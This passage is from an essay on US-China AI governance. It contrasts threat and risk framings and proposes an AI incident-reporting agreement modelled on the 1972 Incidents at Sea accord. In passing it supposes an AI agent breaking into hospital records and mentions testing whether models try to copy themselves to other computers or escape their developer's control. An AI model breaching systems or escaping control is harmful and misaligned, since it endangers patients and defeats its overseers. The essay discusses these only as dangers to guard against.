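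Some of these approaches have already appeared in AI policy. The New Delhi summit declaration said little about catastrophe, which looks like silencing. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute, which lists human enemies, is closer to replacement, though its work on loss of control continued. Rearticulation would require the United States and China to settle the issues they are competing over, including Taiwan. The realistic aim is therefore change through stabilization, in which the two countries keep competing but do not treat accidents as hostile acts.

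### One incident described in two ways

Olaf Corry proposed the idea of riskification in 2012, while studying climate politics. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, he separates the direct causes of harm from the conditions that make harm possible. Security policy defends something against a threat, while risk policy tries to "govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (quoted in Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*). Risk policy replaces emergency measures with long-term programs that make the protected thing less vulnerable.

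Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, breaks into the records of forty American hospitals. The agent runs on a Chinese company's model, and for the first week nobody knows whether a person told it to break in.

| | Described as a threat | Described as a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | China, or hackers it protects | An unrepaired software flaw and an agent with too much access and too little supervision |
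| Who acts | The White House, the NSA and the military | The hospitals, the software's maker, the model's developer and regulators in both countries |
| Measures | Sanctions, a secret investigation, a retaliatory cyberattack | Repairs, limits on unsupervised agents, a published account of the failure |
| End point | The attacker gives up | None, though incidents should become rarer |

Both descriptions could be accurate. If a Chinese officer ordered the break-in, repairs alone would leave that officer free to try elsewhere. But the flaw needs repairing in any case, and repairing it also stops criminals, other governments and stray agents, which deterring Beijing would not do. It is therefore better to start with the measures on the right. They will still have been worth taking if the break-in turns out to be deliberate, whereas a retaliatory attack over an accident would be very hard to undo.

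The distinction between threat and risk is not always clear. Morsut and Engen count pandemic lockdowns as riskification because the authorities explained them openly, yet few peacetime measures are more extraordinary than a lockdown. Hobson and Corry also warn that risk language can spread security measures more widely, because a threat is specific and close, while there is always another possible risk to guard against. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which extends this reasoning to worldwide surveillance. A government that tried to control every condition under which AI might do harm could end up monitoring many computers with no end date.

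### What 25 American texts can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the fullest case for using risk language about AI. They studied 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and news outlets, and tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading.

Government bodies differed a great deal. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounted for 20% of the tags and "militarization" for less than 2%. In a 2019 interim report by the National Security Commission on AI, "regulation" accounted for 3% and "militarization" for 11%, and the report referred to China 696 times. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" accounted for 44%.

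Not all the scientists who wrote about humanity presented AI as a threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the 2023 extinction statement as threat language. They classify the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, as risk language because the participants named a possible catastrophe and then asked for research and international rules.

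Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policies than identifying threats. But their counts show only that different bodies use different language, and part of that difference comes from their jobs, since Congress created the commission to think about national security. The commission's report and Biden's order also came from different administrations, four years apart. The researchers don't report checking whether a second person would have tagged the passages the same way, and they did not measure the effects of the language.

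Biden's order is an awkward example for them because it is their model of risk language, yet it also required the national security memorandum that told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. They acknowledge that threat language can do some good, too. A government that makes laboratories protect their models from Chinese spies also keeps those models away from terrorists, and the United States gave up its biological weapons for national security reasons before it negotiated a treaty. Their preference for risk language is sensible, but it is based on their reasoning about policy, not on the coding.

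### The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other at sea by bumping ships, practicing mock attacks and flying low over each other's decks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes by an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew.

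The Soviet Union accepted the invitation in late 1970. The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to practical discussion between naval staffs, away from political attention. The two countries signed the agreement on May 25, 1972, the day before they signed SALT I.

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, lists what the U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea required. Ships had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals. A ship spying on another had to stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews could not simulate attacks, shine lights onto a ship's bridge or perform aerobatics overhead, and each navy had to give notice of dangerous exercises. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country built,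 where they sailed or whom they watched. It also set no fixed minimum distances, because Washington refused Moscow's request for them.

Naval officers ran the agreement instead of diplomats. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers this one secret of its success, because some of these officers might have to apply the rules at sea. If a crew broke the rules, the other navy complained through its attaché, and the two navies reviewed such cases at a yearly meeting. An American diplomat quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had violated the agreement and promising to punish him, which the diplomat called unheard of in arms control. An admiral could admit this to another admiral because it reflected badly only on the pilot, whereas a foreign minister would have been conceding a point to the enemy.

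The Soviet navy had its own reasons to cooperate. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, report that its leaders worried about inexperienced captains operating far from home. The navy was also the only Soviet service with a formal American partner, which probably helped it compete for money in Moscow.

Pedrozo says that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Détente was partly responsible, and incidents had also dropped in 1968 and 1969, before the agreement. But that earlier improvement ended in 1970, while the agreement continued after détente ended.

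The Incidents at Sea Agreement never stopped harassment entirely. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history by David Winkler, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. In 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew low over an American destroyer in the Baltic. But American and Russian officers were still due to hold their yearly consultations in Moscow in May 2021, and eleven other NATO members had signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union.

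### Incident reports, shared tests and pathogens

An AI agreement of this kind would limit how countries use AI without limiting its capabilities, so neither the United States nor China would have to train smaller models. They could promise to keep autonomous agents out of each other's hospitals and power grids, and to mark their agents so that the operator of a foreign network could tell whose they were.

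The incident channel that grew out of the Super Intelligence Dialogue is a start, but it has no equivalent of the naval officers. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Both men also negotiate on trade, so either might hesitate to admit an accident during a tariff dispute.

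The scope of such a channel matters as well as who runs it. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements to give notice before launching missiles and finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the parties have too few interests in common. This favors a short list of AI events that each government must report, though an agreement that requires very little may last without preventing much.

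Shared testing methods could help before anything goes wrong. Laboratories in both countries could run the same test of whether a model tries to copy itself to another computer, without exchanging models. The Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities that scientists from both countries helped write in 2025, compares this kind of sharing to rival aircraft makers exchanging safety information. As with the launch locks of the 1960s, each country gains if the other keeps control of its systems. Sharing the results would be harder than sharing the test, because the results would show a rival how capable each model was.

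Yang wants an early-warning system for AI like the ones used for disease, and thinks a hotline between two capitals is the wrong model for most AI risk. A few states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under clear chains of command, but AI models spread through ordinary commerce. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. An accident could easily begin with a customer in Brazil or Kenya, and officials in Washington and Beijing might be the last to hear of it.

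A serious weakness of disease reporting, however, is that it can hurt the countries that report. International rules require a country to report an outbreak within 24 hours of judging that it might become an international emergency. South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and dozens of countries responded by banning travelers from southern Africa. An AI company that expected similar treatment would have a good reason to stay quiet. American aviation deals with this problem better because pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and they usually escape penalties if the mistake was unintentional.

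### Objections to the calm approach

Calm language may not move governments in time. The naval agreement took four years from the first American proposal, and Redden and Saunders think that fear of escalation did most to persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate. More than 200 Soviet ships had taken part in a single exercise in 1970, which showed how many vessels one collision might draw in. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe find a similar dependence on fear in climate politics. They argue that apocalyptic language rarely led to extraordinary measures and mostly supported ordinary risk management, which depended on that language for its justification.

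If AI works the same way, extinction warnings are less likely to set off an emergency response than the backfire claim suggests, and risk managers would lose something useful if the warnings stopped. Supporters of risk language can reply that it doesn't require playing down the danger. The scientists at the International Dialogues spoke of catastrophe and then proposed fairly mundane remedies, and messages that raised fear and then reduced it also did better in McGillen's experiments. But risk language doesn't make negotiations any faster, and developers now replace their leading models within months.

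Technical language can also hide a real conflict of interest. The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime safety in 1998, yet in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot. In 2009 Chinese vessels tried to snag a cable towed by an American surveillance ship. Redden and Saunders conclude that the rules were adequate but that China sometimes chose to break them, using the risk of a collision to discourage the surveillance. One Chinese officer told Americans that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more." The Soviet Union had been easier to persuade because by 1970 it had its own spy ships off the American coast, and the US Navy could harass them in return.

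An AI agreement would have the same trouble with a government's deliberate acts. A state that uses AI to steal secrets would only use a reporting channel to make excuses. The agreement should therefore begin with events that neither government wants, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and leave espionage to the people who already argue about it. The 1972 agreement similarly made spying at sea safer without trying to end it.

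People who present AI as a risk to manage also cannot stop others from talking about enemies. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending federal money on direct cooperation with China without special approval, even on technical subjects. Congress could easily restrict cooperation with China on AI safety research in the same way.

The naval talks survived a good deal of hostile language. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how they nearly broke down in the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The US Navy complained of eight violations that April around one of its ships in the Barents Sea, and its commander considered postponing the yearly meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans went to Moscow. The meetings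 continued while President Reagan was calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In 1983 his navy secretary said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the meetings, "those practices stopped."

In 1980, the Americans refused the usual lavish entertainment outside Moscow to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. Their Soviet hosts were hurt and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy hadn't carried out the invasion.
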